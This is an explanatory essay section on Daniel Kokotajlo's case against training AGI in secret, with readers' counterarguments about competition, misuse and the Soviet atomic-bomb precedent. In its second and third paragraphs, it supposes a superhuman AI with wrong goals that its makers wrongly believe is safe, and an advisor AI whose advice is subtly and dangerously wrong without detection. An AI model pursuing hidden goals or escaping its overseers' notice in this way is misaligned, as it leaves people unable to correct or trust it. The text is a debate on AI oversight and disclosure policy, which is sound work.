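### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that companies shouldn't keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) secret. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that AI companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it existed. He expected them to wait longer with AGI, for fear of public anger, competitors and being shut down by the government.

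Kokotajlo's main objection is that only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman AI that has the wrong goals but that its makers believe is safe. If they did control it, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else, and might be tempted to use that power to avoid answering for their earlier decisions.

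The same problem applies to an advisor that only answers questions, because an owner who tells few people about it to prevent leaks also has fewer people who might discover that its advice is subtly wrong. If each person who knew about the advisor had a 1% chance a year of noticing a dangerous flaw, the same as the chance of leaking in the earlier example, ten people would have just under a 10% chance of finding the flaw within a year, while 500 would almost certainly find it.

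Kokotajlo used to think openness was worse, because announcing progress would make rivals race harder and someone careless or aggressive might win. He changed his mind because he came to think rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out even if the American public doesn't, just as the Soviet Union learned of the wartime atomic bomb project while it was still secret from Congress. He now takes the danger of concentrated power more seriously, even in the hands of people he would once have trusted.

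He doesn't want companies to publish the models themselves. He proposes that they:

- promise not to train AGI in secret
- publish the capabilities of their best internal systems once these pass an agreed level
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use inside the company
- publish their reasons for believing that the systems are safe, and let employees criticise them freely

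One reader makes the strongest case for secrecy, arguing that these measures would help competitors a great deal. They would show competitors which research directions work, help them raise very large investments and let them train their own models on the AI's answers. American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project, so they might learn much more from an announcement than a foreign government would. The reader also worries about misuse, though other commenters think monitoring and limits on each researcher's use could reduce that risk considerably.

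The Soviet example also weakens Kokotajlo's argument, because Stalin started a crash programme only after Hiroshima, despite years of reports from his spies. Rivals who know about an advisor may not race as hard as they can until a public success persuades their leaders to fund the effort. Kokotajlo's view is more plausible for companies that are already spending all the money they can raise.

Disclosure can also be partial. Rivals learned something about an unreleased model's mathematical ability from OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, but not how well it would advise a general or a trader. Pruet and colleagues say it is hard to know when revealing a secret capability makes the world more stable. They also warn that a small data centre might produce important advances that outsiders have almost no way of seeing.
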